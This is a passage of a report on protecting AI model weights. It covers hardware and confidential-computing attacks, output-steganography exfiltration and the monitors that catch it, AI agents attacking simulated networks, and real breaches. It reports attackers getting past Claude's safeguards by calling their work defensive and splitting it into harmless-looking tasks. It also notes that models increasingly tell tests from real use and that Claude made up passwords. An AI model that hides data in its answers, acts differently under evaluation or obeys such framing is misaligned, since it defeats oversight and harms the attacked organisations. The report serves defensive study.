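Shared chips can also leak data. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits found that some graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, did not clear a fast working memory between programs, so a second program on the same chip could read what the first had left behind. On one AMD card, the second program could collect about 181 megabytes per question to a small chatbot, enough to reconstruct the answer. The flaw affected chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm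 and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in Nvidia's, which most large AI data centres use. In a 2020 experiment by Wei and colleagues, also cited by Carlini and colleagues, an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers. A company can avoid most of this risk by not sharing its machines with outsiders.

### Confidential computing and attacks on it

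Renting a whole machine gets rid of the neighbours but not of the landlord. Whoever operates a computer can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is supposed to let the owner of a model use somebody else's machine without trusting that person. A typical system works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor.
2. When a protected session starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in it and signs the fingerprint, using a key that it can trace back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation.
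3. The model's owner checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
4. If both are right, the owner sends the session the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The processor decrypts the weights for its own use and encrypts whatever it writes to outside memory, so that the operator sees only scrambled data.

The owner relies entirely on the signature in the second step. An attacker who steals a signing key can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the owner will then send it the key to the weights.

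Three research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat some of these protections by putting a small device between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) broke both Intel and AMD protections with about $50 of parts, on servers with an older type of memory called DDR4. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) used less than $1,000 of equipment to record DDR4 traffic and extract an Intel signing key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. The team obtained signing keys from fully updated machines and used them to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips as well.

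These attacks exploit a compromise that chipmakers made for speed. The processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so an observer can recognise repeats. It also can't reliably detect when someone puts back an old value. Better designs exist, but they slow the machine or limit how much memory it can protect. *TEE.fail* also required control of the machine's operating system, which an operator already has.

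In January 2026, researchers at the German centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious operator tamper with a protected session using only software. AMD issued fixes, which a company can install in days, but a weakness in how a processor encrypts memory may last until the company buys new machines.

The researchers worked on machines in their own laboratories, and none of them took a frontier model's weights. An attacker would find it much easier to obtain the $50 device than to get past the guards at a company's own well-guarded data centre. The results matter more to a company that rents its computers, because the people it most wants to exclude can open the server. Intel and AMD have said that they do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

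Thiergart and colleagues therefore consider current products inadequate for SL5. They want tamper protection for the computing cores and memory of AI chips, and encryption for the links between chips. They also object that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a compromised processor puts the AI chip at risk too. An attacker might also combine several permitted programs into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses both problems by leaving the main processor out and having the AI chip check the order of its tasks. Companies that want such features by 2028 have to negotiate with chip suppliers now.

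### Catching weights hidden in a model's answers

An intruder who takes over a server running the model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. The company may watch for large transfers, but the server has to keep sending answers. A language model usually chooses its next token partly at random, and a compromised server can instead base that choice on the next few bits of the stolen file. The text still reads normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and extracts the bits.

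*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) describes a way to detect stolen data hidden in a model's answers. The company fixes the random numbers for each answer in advance, and a separate, trusted machine repeats some of the calculations. If the first server has not been tampered with, the two should agree on almost every token. Small rounding differences between chips occasionally change a token, so the check has to allow a few mismatches, and a thief can hide data only within that allowance.

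The scheme was tested on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible before, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. The detector wrongly flagged about one token in 10,000.

With a slowdown of that size, stealing a 2-terabyte file would take more than 16 years instead of 30 days. If the thief could first compress the weights sixteenfold, as in the compression research described earlier, it would take about a year. But a 50-kilobyte description of a training method would still get out in seconds, as it would under caps on outgoing data.

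The scheme works only if the intruder can't control the checking machine and other ways of leaking data, such as the timing of the answers, are blocked. A busy service also produces so many tokens that even rare false alarms add up. At a rate of one in 10,000, a billion tokens would produce 100,000 false alarms. The company has to keep judging whether the pattern of mismatches is suspicious as more arrive. An ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable if someone checks it repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks significant. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies a type of test designed for continuous checking, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts.

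### AI systems attacking simulated networks

So far the attackers in these experiments have been people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI models can carry out an attack themselves. It built an imitation corporate network, called a cyber range, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The steps include stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The institute first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete all the steps, and later raised the estimate to 20.

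*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test.

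In April 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what AI can now do on this range. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

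The test network had deliberate weaknesses and no security staff or software to block the attack, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. Taking over an office network is also only part of stealing model weights from a company that stores them separately.

Tests can also understate what AI attackers can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. Human attackers can also step in when a model gets stuck, as they have in some real operations. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that AI can now do much of the skilled work of breaking into a poorly defended network. This matters for RAND's attack classes, which assume that an operation's strength depends on how many specialists it can afford.

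### Weaknesses in cryptography

Nearly every defence in this section relies on cryptography, which protects the weights as they move between data centres and lets a processor prove its identity. Attackers usually get around it by exploiting mistakes in the software that implements it. Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to find such mistakes in major cryptographic libraries, and in July 2026 it reported that the model had also found flaws in the underlying mathematics.

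Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It discovered a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. One of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed using the symmetry as infeasible, but another found a way to do it.

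The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to reach the security their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. No product had used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

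Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher for most encrypted data. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it requires an impossible amount of data and does not threaten the full cipher. Anthropic's model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Other models can also find attacks on cryptography. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks.

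On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a potentially more serious problem. Each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies had judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot check either assessment without the details.

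The companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. One reason for urgency is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it later. Two computers usually begin a secure connection by using public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, which then encrypts everything else they send. Someone who records the whole exchange and later learns to break the public-key step can work out the secret key and decrypt the recording. Upgrading the connection protects only what the computers send afterwards. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

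How much this matters to an AI company depends on how long its secrets stay valuable. If the company switches encryption methods in mid-2027 and an attacker breaks the old one in 2029, a product plan the attacker recorded before the switch will be worthless, but a training method might still be useful. Breaking a signature method would not reveal old messages, but it would let an attacker forge approval for new software, which would defeat a weight enclave that runs only signed programs.

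The new standards may eventually need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company saw no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and remains confident in both. Companies would be wise to build systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly.

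Anthropic and OpenAI now have to keep the unpublished weaknesses secret. An intelligence service would value them highly, and they may be short enough to memorise. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so a competitor with a strong enough model might find the same weaknesses without stealing anything.

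## What large cyberattacks on other organisations show

Laboratory tests measure one weakness at a time, but a real intruder has to find a way in, avoid detection, reach something valuable and get it out. The best public accounts of intruders doing all of this come from outside the AI industry. The victims include some of the world's largest technology firms and two American intelligence agencies.

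### Google and Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered intruders in its corporate network. One way in was a zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer that let a malicious page take over a visitor's computer. Google disclosed the attack a month later in *A new approach to China* (2010), saying that the intruders had operated from China, stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora.

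The other victims included Adobe, Yahoo, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical. Only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

The group behind Aurora was particularly interested in login systems. It looked for their source code, the names of the engineers who worked on them and where companies kept the cryptographic keys. Security firms also link the group to a 2011 theft from the company RSA, in which intruders took the secret keys behind login tokens that tens of millions of people used. Intruders could likewise steal a list of the engineers who run an AI company's access controls long before they stole any model weights. Losing the list would seem minor,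 but it would make the weights easier to steal.

### Microsoft's lost key

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials. Google's analysts later connected it to the Aurora group. The Cyber Safety Review Board reconstructed the intrusion from interviews with 20 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

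When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The email servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens in other people's names. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for old keys that were still active.

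The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of a software error, it also worked for business and government accounts, which gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. But the group entered only the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It had access to some of them for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes that the group limited its targets partly to avoid detection.

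A Microsoft customer, the State Department, discovered the theft. On 15 June 2023, its analysts noticed odd activity in their mail system, and the next day an alert they had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few of the other victims had. It had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected somebody's device, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens.

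Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, from a dishonest insider to a secret quantum computer. Nine months later it had not confirmed any of them. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory that the system saves when a program fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

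Microsoft also suspected a connection to a break-in in 2021, when Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. The group had infected the machine before the purchase, and Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials that worked on it. No direct evidence connects the two intrusions, and Microsoft did not have the logs to find out how or when the key was stolen.

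Brundage argues that private keys show how a company can use a secret constantly and still protect it. In this case, Microsoft lost a secret of that kind, its signing key. But the board found that other large cloud providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The case shows that a rich and experienced company may fail to protect a key, but not that protecting one is impossible.

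While the board was still working, a Russian intelligence group broke into Microsoft too. According to Microsoft, the group began in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication, a precaution that RAND includes in its lowest security level. From there the group reached the email of senior executives and security staff, where it looked for information about itself. Microsoft noticed on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after the attack began. In March, Microsoft added that the group had used secrets from the stolen emails to reach some of the company's source code.

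### Two intelligence agencies lose their hacking tools

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 it helped the WannaCry malware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupt British hospitals. The US government has never publicly explained how the group obtained the tools.

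On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal investigation, describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. Its investigators judged that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of material in spring 2016. They could not be more precise about the amount because the network did not record what its users did.

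The tools were on a network for software developers that met every CIA requirement at the time. Its users shared administrator passwords, and no effective controls stopped them from copying files to removable storage. Most of the sensitive tools had no internal barriers around them, and users could see old data indefinitely. The investigators blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. A research company that wants its staff to share ideas quickly may be tempted to do the same.

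The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks made it public, about a year later. If the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the CIA investigators wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The investigators concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, a separate location where the developers kept the finished versions of their tools. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools, although the folder held newer ones that were easier to exploit.

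This is some of the best public evidence that large, specially guarded files are easier to protect from theft. The thief, the network and the agency were the same in both cases, and the main differences were the size of the files and the protection around them. The conclusion is still an inference from what WikiLeaks published. Large size also does not always prevent theft. In 2016, federal agents seized about 50 terabytes of digital data from an NSA contractor's home, though not all of it was classified.

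### Attacks through suppliers and phone networks

A careful organisation can still let an intruder in by installing an update. In 2019, Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations manage their networks. By September they were testing whether they could alter Orion's code unnoticed. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly distributed the intruders' malicious code in official updates, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. The intruders then chose about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies to target further.

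FireEye, a security company and one of the customers, uncovered the operation in December 2020 after its staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. By then the intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. At least 15 months had passed since the first tests on Orion's code.

The intruders added their code before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the malicious updates carried the company's genuine digital signature. This is a problem for any design that relies on signed software, including the weight enclaves in the draft SL5 Standard, because a genuine signature doesn't prove that whoever approved the program checked it closely enough.

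F5 makes equipment that directs and protects internet traffic for many large organisations. In October 2025 it disclosed that a state-backed group had gained long-term access to the systems where F5 develops its products, and had copied some source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the intrusion in August but did not say how the group got in. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its software. Even so, the US government ordered federal agencies to update their F5 devices quickly, because someone who has the code can search it for further flaws.

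Hackers can also intercept a company's communications through systems it doesn't control, such as telephone networks. In 2024, US officials revealed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had penetrated major American telephone companies. By that December, the count was at least nine. The group had collected records of who called whom, listened to some calls and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. A joint advisory by American and allied agencies in August 2025 traced the wider campaign back to at least 2021. The agencies had seen the group use known flaws in routers and similar equipment, but had not seen it use zero-days.

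An AI company can encrypt its own messages but cannot secure a phone company's routers. A foreign intelligence service could learn from call records which researchers talk to one another late at night before a big training run, or which have been calling recruiters. That kind of information helps the service bribe or recruit people.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The famous cases might be unusual. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers a larger sample, the investigations that the Google-owned security company carried out in 2025. The median intruder stayed undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote technology jobs under false identities.

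The longest intrusions, averaging 393 days, involved Brickstorm, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that intruders install it on equipment such as routers and remote-access gateways, where ordinary security software does not run. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover an intruder who has been there for a year, they can no longer find out how the intrusion started or what was taken.

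These figures allow a rough test of the data caps in the draft SL5 Standard. The median espionage intruder has more than six times as long as it would take to copy a 2-terabyte weight file under the hypothetical cap of 10 megabits per second. To make the transfer take 122 days, a company would need a cap of about 1.5 megabits per second, and to make it take 393 days, about half a megabit per second.

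The figures probably make defenders look faster at detecting intruders than they are, because investigators can only time intrusions that somebody eventually discovers. A break-in that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2028 does not appear in the 2025 data, and one that nobody notices never appears. On the other hand, organisations hire Mandiant for serious incidents, so those that catch an intruder within an hour may never call.

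In the 2025 investigations, 52% of the organisations first found evidence of the attack themselves, 34% heard about it from an outsider, and 14% heard from the attackers. The attackers usually made contact because they wanted a ransom, whereas a spy who has copied an AI model has no reason to reveal the theft.

### Attacks run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group told Claude that the work was defensive and for a security firm, and split it into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes made up passwords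 or presented public information as secret. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could check little of its account.

By the following summer, attackers had done something similar, apparently without using an American company's service. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government over four days in July. According to Dream, an Israeli security firm, as many as eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers built the agents from two free software packages and told the model, which Dream could not identify, that the attack was an authorised test. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had attacked government agencies.

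Anthropic could watch the earlier campaign because the attackers were its customers. Nobody can watch attackers this way when they run an open-weight model on their own machines. Lee argues that this makes attacks harder to trace, and adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report on criminal use of their products. The public evidence will also become less complete, because AI companies' reports will increasingly miss attackers who have learned to avoid their services.

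State hackers could work on an industrial scale before they had AI agents. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The contractor's operation, which had run since May 2018, scanned networks around the world for weak points, and in September 2024 it broke into Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. AI makes this sort of work possible for people who could not put eight years of engineering into it.

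On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software written for security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. They combined it with cheap open models or access bought from illicit resellers. The best-known package, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

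The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but they were easy to detect because they were noisy. The agency warned that agents designed for stealth could be harder to detect. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

On 5 December the FBI described similar attacks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (A Trump administration order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Since at least October, largely automated campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The AI agents often combined several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. They also took over service accounts and access tokens, which programs use to identify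 themselves to one another. The FBI advised organisations to replace permanent credentials with ones that soon expire. This would also have made Microsoft's 2016 key useless by 2023. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

The NCSC's reassurance applies to attacks that the agency has seen, most of which seem to be low-effort attempts on organisations that have left a weakness exposed. A priority operation by a leading state against one well-guarded company is a different problem, and the agency might not see it. Good practice also has to cover every account and system in an organisation. Microsoft knew how to use multifactor authentication and retire old keys, but it missed one forgotten test account and one neglected system. The NCSC warned that AI can now find in minutes an oversight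 that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

A week after that post, the agency said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Companies that build these models can search their own networks with a stronger system than most attackers have, at least until a rival catches up or somebody steals it.

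### Do these cases predict what will happen to AI companies?

The pessimistic argument is that if the CIA and Microsoft could not protect their secrets from a disgruntled employee or a foreign spy agency, a young AI company in a hurry should not expect to do better. The CIA screens its employees with background checks and polygraphs and can have leakers prosecuted, and Microsoft sells security products to governments. The same few hacking groups also return to the same kinds of target for decades, and stealing from an AI company would suit them well.

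The main objection is that these cases are famous because the defence failed. Nobody writes an official report about a signing key that was not stolen. Estimating how often states succeed requires knowing how many comparable secrets they tried to steal, which nobody outside the intelligence services knows.

Undetected theft distorts the record in the opposite direction. The CIA learned of its loss only because the thief wanted publicity. Even victims who discover a theft may keep quiet, as most of the Aurora companies did. Outsiders learn details largely by luck. The CIA's investigation became public because lawyers used part of it as evidence in court, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*).

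The famous intrusions show little about how often organisations lose secrets, because the number of public cases also depends on how many victims notice and go public. Suppose that 1,000 organisations have secrets that foreign states want. If 10% of them lose those secrets over a decade, half of the victims notice and one in five of those go public, the world hears about ten cases. It also hears about ten if 80% lose them, one in eight of the victims notice and one in ten of those go public.

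The intruders in these cases mostly took emails, source code, keys and hacking tools. These resemble an AI company's plans, training code and algorithmic secrets, so the cases are a fairly direct warning about those. They are weaker evidence about a terabyte-sized file under special protection. The CIA's Gold folder suggests that such protection can help, but the NSA contractor took 50 terabytes, so a file's size alone may not keep it safe.

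Most of the known failures were avoidable. Replacing keys, monitoring networks and closing old accounts might have stopped these attacks, but attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, and they have others. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, it saw Storm-0558 turn almost immediately to phishing, or deceptive messages, to try to get back into the same mailboxes. Nobody knows what the group would have done in May if the key had never worked. Fixing the obvious weaknesses makes an attack harder, which may be enough to stop a less determined attacker, but these cases don't show what resources a state would commit to stealing a frontier model.

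The record is more useful for judging what a company says about itself. When a company reports no evidence of theft, how much that tells us depends on how far back its logs go and whether they cover the systems that hold its secrets. The CIA, for example, had no evidence of theft in February 2017, a month before the WikiLeaks announcement.

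## Breaches at AI companies and their suppliers

Publicly known breaches at AI companies and their suppliers have exposed material ranging from complete model weights to customers' invoices. The earliest involved weights that a company had already chosen to share.

### Early leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The largest model's 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

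The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak.

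Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had given complete copies to other organisations and relied on them not to pass the files on. A company that only sells access to a model over the internet avoids this risk, because its customers never hold the weights.

In OpenAI's first known breach, early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. According to the New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

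Outsiders still don't know which ideas the hacker read or whether anyone used them. An internal forum is a good place to look for algorithmic secrets because employees explain their work there to colleagues who haven't been following it, and those explanations also help a thief understand it. In a memo to the board responding to the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

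### The LiteLLM attack

In spring 2026, an attack on a free piece of software led to a theft from a company that supplies several rival AI developers. That theft reportedly helped a group of outsiders use a model that Anthropic had restricted.

The software, LiteLLM, lets a program use AI models from many companies through a single interface. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. LiteLLM needs a password or key for each service it connects to, and developers often install it on machines that hold other credentials, so it is an attractive target for attackers who want access to other systems.

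In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the attack to Trivy, a third-party security scanner that attackers had tampered with. An automated system scanned LiteLLM's code with Trivy before each release, but it was not set to use a specific version that the team had already checked. It also ran Trivy in the same environment as the permanent passwords for publishing new releases, so the tampered copy could read them.

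On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. People download LiteLLM about 90,000 times in an average 40-minute period, although many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, then sent them to the attackers. One of the two versions ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

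Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. A fairly simple precaution protected some users. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains customers who ran its official container image, a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones.

LiteLLM replaced its passwords, separated the steps of its release process and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature did not show that the version was safe, because the intruders had got in before it was signed, as also happened with the SolarWinds updates. Earlier, in May, a separate campaign had put malicious code into more than 170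 software packages, including one that developers use to connect to Mistral's models.

### What Mercor knew about its customers

The March attack reached Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

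The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, and began auctioning the rest. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, as summarised by The Next Web, the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the theft, and Nolan found it unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

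If those figures are right, video and identity documents made up nearly three quarters of the stolen data by size. That data matters to the more than 40,000 people whose details may have leaked, but is of little interest to a rival AI company. The data valuable to a rival could have taken up very little space. Suppose a developer orders 5,000 tax problems, each with a checklist of a few kilobytes for grading the answers. A rival could learn from the order which skill the developer wants to improve and what it considers a good answer. Someone who could compare such orders from four competing developers would know things about their priorities that the developers didn't know about each other.

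Wired reported that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, what instructions they give to data labelers and how they plan their training, but it is not clear that the thieves got this material. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, which a spokesman confirmed in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Anthropic declined to comment. Meta's decision suggests that it thought the risk to its methods was real, but it might also have paused because it didn't yet know what it had lost.

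The contractors' lawsuits may eventually produce more evidence. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The suits mainly concern privacy and labour law, but the exposed material included screenshots of contractors' computers, and any taken during work for an AI developer could show that developer's instructions.

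When competitors share a supplier, it also weakens each company's own security. Meta could have kept its data selection methods on an isolated network and still lost them through a breach at Mercor. RAND's highest security levels deal with suppliers of hardware and software, but a company that buys human judgement has to tell the supplier what it wants judged.

### Outsiders use Anthropic's restricted model

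In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before a wider release. About two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

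An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through the systems of one of its outside suppliers.

The remaining details come from one unnamed person and documents that Bloomberg viewed. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group worked out where the model was online using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that this information included the naming formats for earlier models. The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice,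 and it still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

If this account is correct, the outsiders needed only a contractor's login and a naming pattern, something few companies would treat as a secret. The incident would also be the most concrete example so far of somebody using information about an AI developer from the Mercor theft. Bloomberg reported it less than a month after the malicious LiteLLM release.

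The group could use Mythos, but nobody has reported that it obtained the model's weights. Its members sent requests to the model and received answers, as a customer would, so Anthropic could still monitor them and cut off their access. It could not have done this if they had stolen the weights.

Temporary access is still enough for some purposes. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and someone who used it for two weeks would keep a record of any flaws they found after losing access. Enough of the model's answers could also help a rival train an imitation, a method called distillation. If the source described the group's requests accurately, they were harmless because its members chose to make harmless requests, so they are not evidence that the restriction worked.

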